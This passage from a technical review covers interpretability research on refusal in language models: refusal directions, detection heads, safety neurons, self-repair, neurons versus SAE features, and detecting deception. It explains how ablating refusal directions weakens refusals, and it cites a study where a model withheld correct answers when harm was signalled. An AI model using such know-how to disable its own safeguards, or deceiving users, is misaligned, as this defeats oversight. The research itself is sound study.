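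Perpendicular directions need not be separate mechanisms. If $v$ is perpendicular to $r$, removing $v$ from a vector leaves the vector's score along $r$ unchanged at that point. But later layers apply nonlinear functions to the altered vector, and their output can change the score along $r$. Wollschläger's team saw this in Gemma 2 2B, where removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the other equally present at every layer. They found several directions that roughly met it, and removing several together had more effect than removing one. But they had optimised every direction towards the same target answers, generated with the original difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the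 mechanisms are.

Causing refusals by adding a direction to the activations is weak evidence about whether refusal depends on one direction or several. Suppose the model refuses whenever its activations score high enough along some vector $w$. Then a large enough push along any vector that points partly towards $w$ will cause a refusal, so countless directions would cause refusals even in a model with a single decision axis.

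In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests with missing information and of questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the eleven made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. The style of the refusals differed: with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, the model stressed that it wasn't human, while with the one for incomplete requests, it gave short expressions of confusion. At a cosine of 0.5, a push of ten units along one direction is also a push of five along the other, which could explain why the refusal rates were so similar.

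Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal better. In 27 of 33 cases (eleven directions in each of three models), removing one direction eliminated less than a quarter of the refusals of harmful prompts. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds eliminated 70% to 87%. The paper's text reports a larger effect for the general safety direction than its table does, so the results for individual directions are less certain. Averaging over a mixture probably cancels much of what is particular to each kind of refusal and keeps what they share. If so, whether a model has a single refusal direction depends partly on which prompts go into the average.

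It's still unclear whether different kinds of refusal share a final stage. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into one part for content-safety refusals and another for deflections. Based on the effects at different layers, it argues that two separate circuits are more likely than two detectors feeding one refusal mechanism. Joad and colleagues studied the same model and found a core of SAE features common to many kinds of refusal, which fits a shared stage better. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) treats the single direction as a first approximation compatible with cones, which is probably the best way to read the 2024 result.

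### Heads that compare tokens and neurons that transform them

Chu, Sun and Weng (*From Detection to Refusal*, 2026) tried to identify the components behind refusal in six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They reasoned that only attention heads move information between token positions, so in "How do I pick a lock?", a neuron at "lock" can respond to lock-picking only after a head has brought in "pick". They therefore looked for harm detection in the heads, and treated neurons as transforming or stabilising a signal already in the residual stream.

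To find harmful detection heads, they used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other. The detection score of a head $h$ is

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\big[a_h(\text{harmful word}) - a_h(\text{neutral word})\big]$$

where $a_h(w)$ is the attention weight that the head puts on the word $w$ from the last token of the prompt, and the average runs over the pairs. (If the word takes up several tokens, the score averages over them.) A head scores high if it puts more weight on "bomb" than on "model".

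For refusal heads and safety neurons, the team looked at what a component writes during the answer. They computed a direction $d_\ell$ for each layer as before, but from the model's answers rather than from the prompts. The alignment coefficient of a component is

$$c = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle o(y_{\text{harm}}),\, d_\ell\rangle\big]$$

where $o(y_{\text{harm}})$ is the vector that the component adds to the stream, averaged over the tokens of the answer to the harmful prompt. For a neuron, this vector is its activation times its column of output weights. Heads with the largest positive coefficients count as refusal heads, and neurons with the largest count as safety neurons. One weakness is that $d_\ell$ keeps its full length, so a component in a layer where the two kinds of answer differ more gets a higher coefficient for the same alignment.

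In the most informative test, the team swapped the detection heads' outputs between paired harmful and neutral prompts. When the model ran a harmful prompt with the outputs from the neutral one, the refusal heads' contribution moved 20% to 35% of the way to its neutral level in five models. The opposite swap moved it 39% to 71% of the way to its harmful level. In Llama 3, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%. The detection heads therefore influence the refusal heads, but much of the signal evidently reaches them by other routes.

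Chu and colleagues also strengthened the components. They doubled the output of the top 3% of detection and refusal heads and, in some models, raised the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by half. Under attacks optimised against the edited models, the average share of safe answers rose from 43% to about 70%, while accuracy on four standard tests fell by about two percentage points. Refusals of borderline harmless prompts also rose in five of the six models, from 32% to 48% in Mistral, so part of the gain seems to be a general shift towards refusing. The team describes the side effects on harmless requests as modest.

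Stronger edits could make the model less safe. Quadrupling the heads' output in Llama 3 instead of doubling it cut the share of safe answers under one attack from 99% to 8%. Under a different attack, strengthening the safety neurons alone helped Llama 3 slightly, but strengthening them when the heads' output was already doubled lowered the share from 89% to 27%. As with the transplanted blocks of weights, a component's effect depends on what the other components are doing.

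Neurons, the finer unit, were also less stable than heads in every model. When the team repeated the search on random 80% subsets of the prompt pairs, the refusal heads overlapped by 79% to 97%, depending on the model, and the safety neurons by 72% to 91%. Subsets that share most of their prompts are a much easier test of stability than the separate datasets Li and colleagues used for safety regions.

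In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested each neuron for higher activity on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and dropped those that were also very active on ordinary exam questions. Almost every neuron's activity differed detectably between harmful and harmless prompts, so statistical significance gave no natural cut-off. The researchers instead kept the 2,500 or so neurons that separated the prompts best, about 0.2% of the total in Qwen2.5-7B. Very few were in the early layers. They were most common in layers 12 to 16 in two Llama models, and most were in layers 15 to 21 in Qwen2.5-7B.

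*Tripwire* conjectures that these neurons both detect harm and trigger refusal, which seems to contradict Chu and colleagues. Much of the disagreement is over what "detect" means. *Tripwire* measures neurons at the last token of the prompt, where they can respond to a harmful word only after attention heads have carried the information there. This could also explain why the early layers have so few safety neurons. A neuron's activity can therefore separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even though the neuron can't itself compare two words.

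These neurons can also cause refusals. When the team held them at their average values for harmful prompts, the success rate of attacks on three models fell from 24–43% to below 2%. The models also refused 13–31% of ordinary requests, having refused none before. The experiment doesn't show how much these neurons contribute to refusals in an unmodified model.

### When removing a head changes nothing

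Suppose two heads, A and B, both write a refusal signal, and either signal is enough to make the model refuse.

| Heads removed | Response to a harmful request | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | |
| A | Refuses | 0 |
| B | Refuses | 0 |
| A and B | Answers | 1 |

A search that removes one head at a time gives both heads a score of zero, although refusal depends entirely on the pair. It misses their interaction, which is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, or 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Testing every pair would reveal it, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

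Redundancy also predicts that switching A off during a harmful request changes nothing, while switching it on during a harmless one causes a refusal. In Chu's swaps, inserting the harmful signal always had more effect than removing it, in all six models. This fits the prediction but doesn't prove redundancy, because an upper limit on the refusal heads' output would produce the same pattern. Chu and colleagues also found that removing their components as a group severely weakened the models' safety, and concluded that the components aren't redundant. But the result shows only that the rest of the model can't replace the group, and the components could still replace one another.

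GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a well-documented case of compensation. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three heads help write that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

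To find such backups, Gong's team measure how much each head matters before and after removing the first three, and rank the heads by the increase. This ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as an irrelevant head, so no score based on these can distinguish the two. Their method needs only one extra test per head, but someone has to choose the first set of heads to remove. In the example of A and B, removing heads one at a time would never identify such a set.

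This kind of compensation is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported it between whole layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reported it for single heads on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda compared a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds directly to the score of the correct next token, with the drop in that score when they replaced the head's output. If the head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied a great deal from token to token.

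Some self-repair requires no backup. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, the step that rescales the stream by its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Another part comes from components that normally work against the head. If an early head adds $x$ to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net contribution is $0.3x$. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. In the GPT-2 Small case, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair to two heads that work this way.

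In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such counterweights explain self-repair in general. Deleting a component gives only one data point, so they varied its signal gradually, from its normal value to the value it takes for the opposite answer. A backup that switches on should show no response at first and then a rising one, whereas a permanent counterweight should respond linearly throughout. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of 81 downstream components responded linearly, 52 as counterweights and 16 as reinforcements. On the GPT-2 Small task, seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, all as counterweights. The responses stopped being linear under larger changes, and the experiments didn't involve refusal.

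If Ahmad and colleagues are right, removing a head can have a small effect because other components were already cancelling most of its contribution, rather than because a spare component took over. Refusal may involve spares too. Joad and colleagues cite a finding by Prakash and colleagues that some refusal features stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones.

### From the direction back to its parts

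A refusal direction can help find redundant heads, as long as both are active. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score along the direction is also a sum, with one term for the output $c_i$ of each component (counting the starting vector as one):

$$\hat r^\top h = \sum_i \hat r^\top c_i$$

Heads A and B would both have large terms, even though removing either one changes nothing.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that in four models the largest single contributions to the refusal direction came from attention, while two MLPs in Qwen3-4B wrote against it. The contributions can be spread across many components. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the ten strongest heads made up 45% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of everything written along the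 direction.

A large term may just mean that a component writes large vectors in every direction. To control for this, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares how strongly attention and MLPs promote refusal words with how strongly they promote 16 sets of random words. The sum also misses indirect contributions. A detection head that only causes a later head to write the signal may have a term near zero, even if refusal depends on it. Removing components and measuring the change in the score catches some of these contributions. However, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) cautions that this method identifies the components that most affect the score without fully describing the circuit.

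A score of 5 along the refusal direction could come from one head that writes 5, from ten heads that write 0.5 each, or from a head that writes 8 and an MLP that writes −3. A direction can therefore summarise refusal, and even control it, without showing which parts compute it. Removing one head shows how much the model loses when other components can compensate. To claim that a set of heads plays no part in refusal, a researcher would at least have to remove the whole set at once, along with any other components that could take over.

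## Single neurons or learned features

Before removing a set of components, researchers have to decide what the smallest components are. In an MLP, the obvious candidates are the neurons, because the model computes each one separately. From about 2020, many researchers came to see neurons as too muddled to interpret, and they turned to features found by SAEs. Several studies in 2026 argue that neurons are much easier to interpret than this view suggests. Better tools and newer models explain part of the change, but the studies also define a neuron's behaviour differently.

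### Why researchers moved to features

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers know exactly what arithmetic a trained network performs but not why it produces the network's behaviour, which makes it hard to certify that a model is safe. One way to start is to describe what each neuron responds to, but researchers found early on that some neurons respond to unrelated things. A neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other evidence that single neurons are hard to interpret. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model responded to an average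 of 3.6 recognisable patterns each.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It could use three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

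The next layer detects a concept by projecting the activations onto that concept's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only A is present, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer detects only A. If A and B are both present, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer detects both at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the layer detects nothing. The scheme therefore works only when the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron's value depends on all three concepts.

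A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the interference would be much milder. But someone looking at single neurons would still see mixtures of features, and would need a trained tool to find the directions.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained such tools on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAEs approximate the residual stream $x$ as

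$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is its activation. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the features' total activity, so most features are zero for any given token. The largest SAE had 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at once. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the team trained the SAE only on text.

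Features also did better in direct comparisons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) compared the two units in a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 on a 14-point scale, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while SAE features looked much clearer. Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet with automated scoring, and features again did better. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still described polysemanticity as widespread.

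But an SAE only approximates the model. Templeton's SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with the output of one of the best SAEs of the time usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

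### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it takes more neurons than features to account for the same behaviour. Its main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

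The team scored each neuron by its estimated effect on this preference, kept the neurons with the highest scores and fixed the rest at their average activation. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of the circuit is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

where $m(\text{none})$ is the preference with every neuron fixed at its average. A value of 1 means that the chosen neurons reproduce the full preference. The team also fixed only the chosen neurons, to see whether the preference disappeared. Around 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, in a model with more than 450,000. (The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units.) Circuits of SAE features needed to be about as large.

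Neurons looked worse than SAE features in earlier comparisons partly because the word "neuron" is ambiguous. Those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the matrix $W_2$ has mixed the hidden units together. Circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the hidden units. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which favors computations that align with single units. A better scoring method closed the rest of the gap with SAE features.

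The neurons in a small circuit may still be hard to interpret, since each of the 200 could respond to many other things in other texts. The tests also ablated only units of the type under study, so in the neuron tests the attention heads could still carry the subject's number to the verb. And grammatical number is a simple property, either singular or plural. A second task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, was closer to reasoning. Small groups of neurons corresponded to intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and the team could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

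### Strong activations, one sign at a time

In October 2026, Cammarata made a more general claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. The other 2% to 4% were still unexplained.

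A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, the activation of neuron $i$ is a product:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the input to the MLP, and $g_i$ and $u_i$ are lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs, so the factor with $g_i$ acts as a gate. The factor with $u_i$ can be positive or negative, so a neuron can fire strongly with either sign. The neuron adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of $w_i$.

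Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, called poles, can make a model look easier to interpret than counting whole neurons does. If every neuron had one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative, every pole would have a single function, but no neuron would.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata accepts that whether this counts as one thing or two is partly a matter of definition, and notes that the 90% depends on where one sets the thresholds for "one thing" and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly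 to other voyages and to steam engines.

The essay's evidence against superposition comes mainly from image models. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things. These results are good evidence that lack of space did not make the original network's neurons hard to interpret, but only indirect evidence about language models.

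It might also explain a contrary result from another early image network, AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's neurons give explanations that are less complete and harder to understand than those from its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The result may not hold for newer architectures.

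*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, measured how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are many separate MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, by 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's firings into modes by which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

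To test whether short descriptions capture what neurons do, researchers had AI agents run experiments and write the descriptions, then gave only the description to another model. That model could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, and it also predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Substituting the predicted strong activations for the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that such a substitution could repair. A model could also use the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

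The 95% score is less impressive if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would make the neuron fire strongly. The token-by-token test is more demanding, and its lower score probably better reflects how much the descriptions leave out.

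### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, changed the unit in another way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", although by the older test it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

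The table uses a made-up neuron to show how much these choices can matter. The neuron has strong positive activations only on passages about sea voyages, strong negative activations only on passages about tax law, and weak activations on all sorts of text. The vector it writes promotes words for boats.

| What the researcher examines | What turns up | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | Voyages, tax law and much else | Many unrelated concepts |
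| Strong activations | Voyages and tax law | Two unrelated concepts |
| Strong activations, each sign separately | Voyages for one sign, tax law for the other | One concept per pole |
| The vector that the neuron writes | Words for boats | One concept |

All four conclusions would be correct, so the 2026 results don't by themselves refute the earlier ones. Which unit is best depends on the use. To make a model say "John" more often, a developer needs to know what the neuron writes. To detect questions about password cracking, a developer needs to know what makes the neuron fire, and this one would also flag Bible study. Neurons can still be useful as detectors, although Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

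Part 1 also addresses the worry that models spread a single fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The fact was still readable from the neurons together, but describing any one of them would explain little about how the model recalls it.

### How many neurons a model needs

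Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of weak activations in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 23 open models. It measured how many neurons in each model have to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

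| Model family | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share would suggest that larger models are sparser, while the number would suggest that they contain more to interpret. Neither figure shows whether each neuron has only one function. The number matters more for following everything a model does on a token, since 286,000 descriptions are far too many for a person to check, even if each is clear. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer, as the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement suggests.

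The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons one counts. Besides the chosen experts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left its neurons untouched. If those neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough.

Another complication is that a mixture-of-experts model sorts tokens before the expert neurons process them. If an expert receives mostly chemistry, its neurons will look selective for chemistry partly because they seldom receive anything else. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. The study doesn't yet include this test for the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on token identity.

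A 2.9% rise in loss may also be a bigger change than it seems. Bushnaq argued, in discussing SAEs, that a small increase in loss can correspond to a large drop in capability, especially when the loss is already low. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 would remain after any amount of training, and the other 0.3 shrinks by 10% with each doubling of training compute. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058 to that 0.3, making the model about as good as one trained with less than a third of the compute. That would still be a much smaller drop than Bushnaq estimated for an SAE at a single layer, although the real figure depends on the model.

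Because the loss is an average over tokens, it can also stay low when the model becomes much worse at predicting a few of them, such as those that begin a refusal.

### Which texts the evidence comes from

The choice of texts could change the results too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), also on LessWrong, argues that interpretability is meant to explain and predict unexpected behaviour, so descriptions have to work on unusual inputs. The post proposes tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether a proposed explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

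Attention heads show why this concern is reasonable. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads across a broad range of text and found that their behaviour rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested. In one of the earlier examples they describe, a head that seemed to produce the next item in a sequence also copied words, made comparisons and produced acronyms on general text. A neuron that looks simple in ordinary text could likewise do something else during a jailbreak. So could an SAE feature, which is a reason to test both units on unusual inputs rather than to prefer one of them.

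### Connections that carry no meaning

Even if every unit had one clear job, the connections between units could still mislead. In a transformer, one unit influences a later one by writing a vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, from which the later unit reads along a vector $r_j$. The direct connection between them is

$$v_{ij} = w_i \cdot r_j$$

which researchers call a virtual weight. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are pairs of units, so many unrelated pairs end up with a sizeable connection. These are interference weights, connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

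Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear examples of these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model could complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the next token with the largest direct connection from "IN" was "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data, so this connection could only make the predictions worse.

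Large connections can arise by chance. The stream in this model has 256 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in magnitude. Across 4,096 possible next tokens, the largest similarity would be about 0.22 even if none of the tokens were related to "IN".

Turner, Wu and Batson scored each connection by its effectiveness and its helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the connection changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the strongest connections from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. Nearly all of the most effective connections were helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

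Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01. But writing out every connection separately had turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights, so about 100 million were left. The paper concludes that removing interference isn't enough to make even this tiny model simple, and suggests that a better choice of units would probably help.

For the MLP, they used learned features because they regard neurons as polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The "utions" example doesn't depend on that choice, because it involves only tokens, whose meaning is obvious. Neurons that are easy to interpret would have the same problem if they communicated through the same crowded residual stream. Arora and colleagues largely avoid it by measuring effects on particular inputs instead of reading the connections from the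 weights, but the resulting circuit may hold only for similar inputs.

### From a readable neuron to deception

Safety investigations usually start from something a model did. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into understandable parts, and now gives more attention to catching misaligned behaviour and finding its causes. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which a description of one neuron seldom reveals.

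A neuron described as "lies and deception" might simply respond to the topic, even if the description predicts its firing well. A model has to represent deception to follow the plot of a spy novel. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet and could change the model's outputs by manipulating such features, but they cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

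To connect the neuron with lying, researchers would need cases that separate the topic of lying from the act. They could have the model summarise a story about a liar, make an honest mistake, and deliberately give a false answer to a question it normally gets right. A neuron that fires for both the story and the deliberate falsehood probably tracks the topic, while one that fires for both the mistake and the deliberate falsehood may track false statements. Even a neuron that fires only for the deliberate falsehood might be responding to the instruction to mislead, so researchers would also have to vary the instruction and test whether switching the neuron off makes the answers true.

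Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work on a related behaviour, withholding a correct answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user intended harm. The researchers traced the drop to the attention heads, where features for detected harm combined with a refusal feature to reduce attention on the correct option. Suppressing that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

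A single feature was therefore enough to control most of the behaviour, but explaining that behaviour required the harm features, the attention heads and the position of the correct answer as well as the feature's label. The refusal feature alone doesn't reveal whether the model had lost access to the answer or was consistently choosing the false option, but the accuracy of 48.1% fits the first explanation better. It is about what guessing would give, whereas a model that knew every answer and always chose the wrong one would score close to 0%.

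## The same activations split into few features or many

Neurons are part of the model, but learned features come from a tool that researchers train to find them. The researchers choose how many features the tool should look for, which affects whether a model seems to have one feature for deception, twenty narrower ones or none.

### How an SAE splits an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

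$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero. Researchers call each entry in the list a latent, to distinguish it from the property of the model it is supposed to capture. Each latent has a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ that controls when it fires and a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ that is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' total activity. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

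The loss doesn't measure whether the latents match concepts that the model uses. Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be meaningful. They set the number of latents, called the dictionary size, before training, and this choice determines how fine-grained the analysis is.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents could have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square would activate two of them. An SAE with nine could have one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the first SAE needs a total activation of 2 to reconstruct the blue square perfectly, and the second needs only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A penalty on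 total activation therefore favours the nine combinations, even though none of those latents represents "blue" alone.

### Are the units complete, and are they atomic?

Leask's team call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set. The team tested completeness and atomicity separately, mostly on eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all for the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

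They tested completeness by stitching, which means copying a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now represents it twice. The outcome depended largely on the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the nearest one in the smaller SAE. Below about 0.7, adding the latent usually reduced the error.

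Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 fell below that threshold when compared with the 768-latent SAE. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the larger one. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some features entirely and describing others too coarsely. Even the SAE with 98,304 latents had about 40% of the smallest SAE's error.

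The other latents in the larger SAE mostly captured information that the smaller one already captured. Some were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, but others resembled several latents at once, like the blue square. To see whether such latents could be broken down, the team trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of about four to describe each original latent.

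One of the original latents fired on Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE split it into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To check that such breakdowns made sense, the team gave descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to GPT-4o-mini and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

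This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs aren't atomic, but weaker evidence about what their parts are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE was also trained for sparsity, so its own units could be combinations too. And the fact that an analyst can split "Einstein" into parts doesn't show that GPT-2 builds it from those parts.

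### Why a deception latent can stay silent

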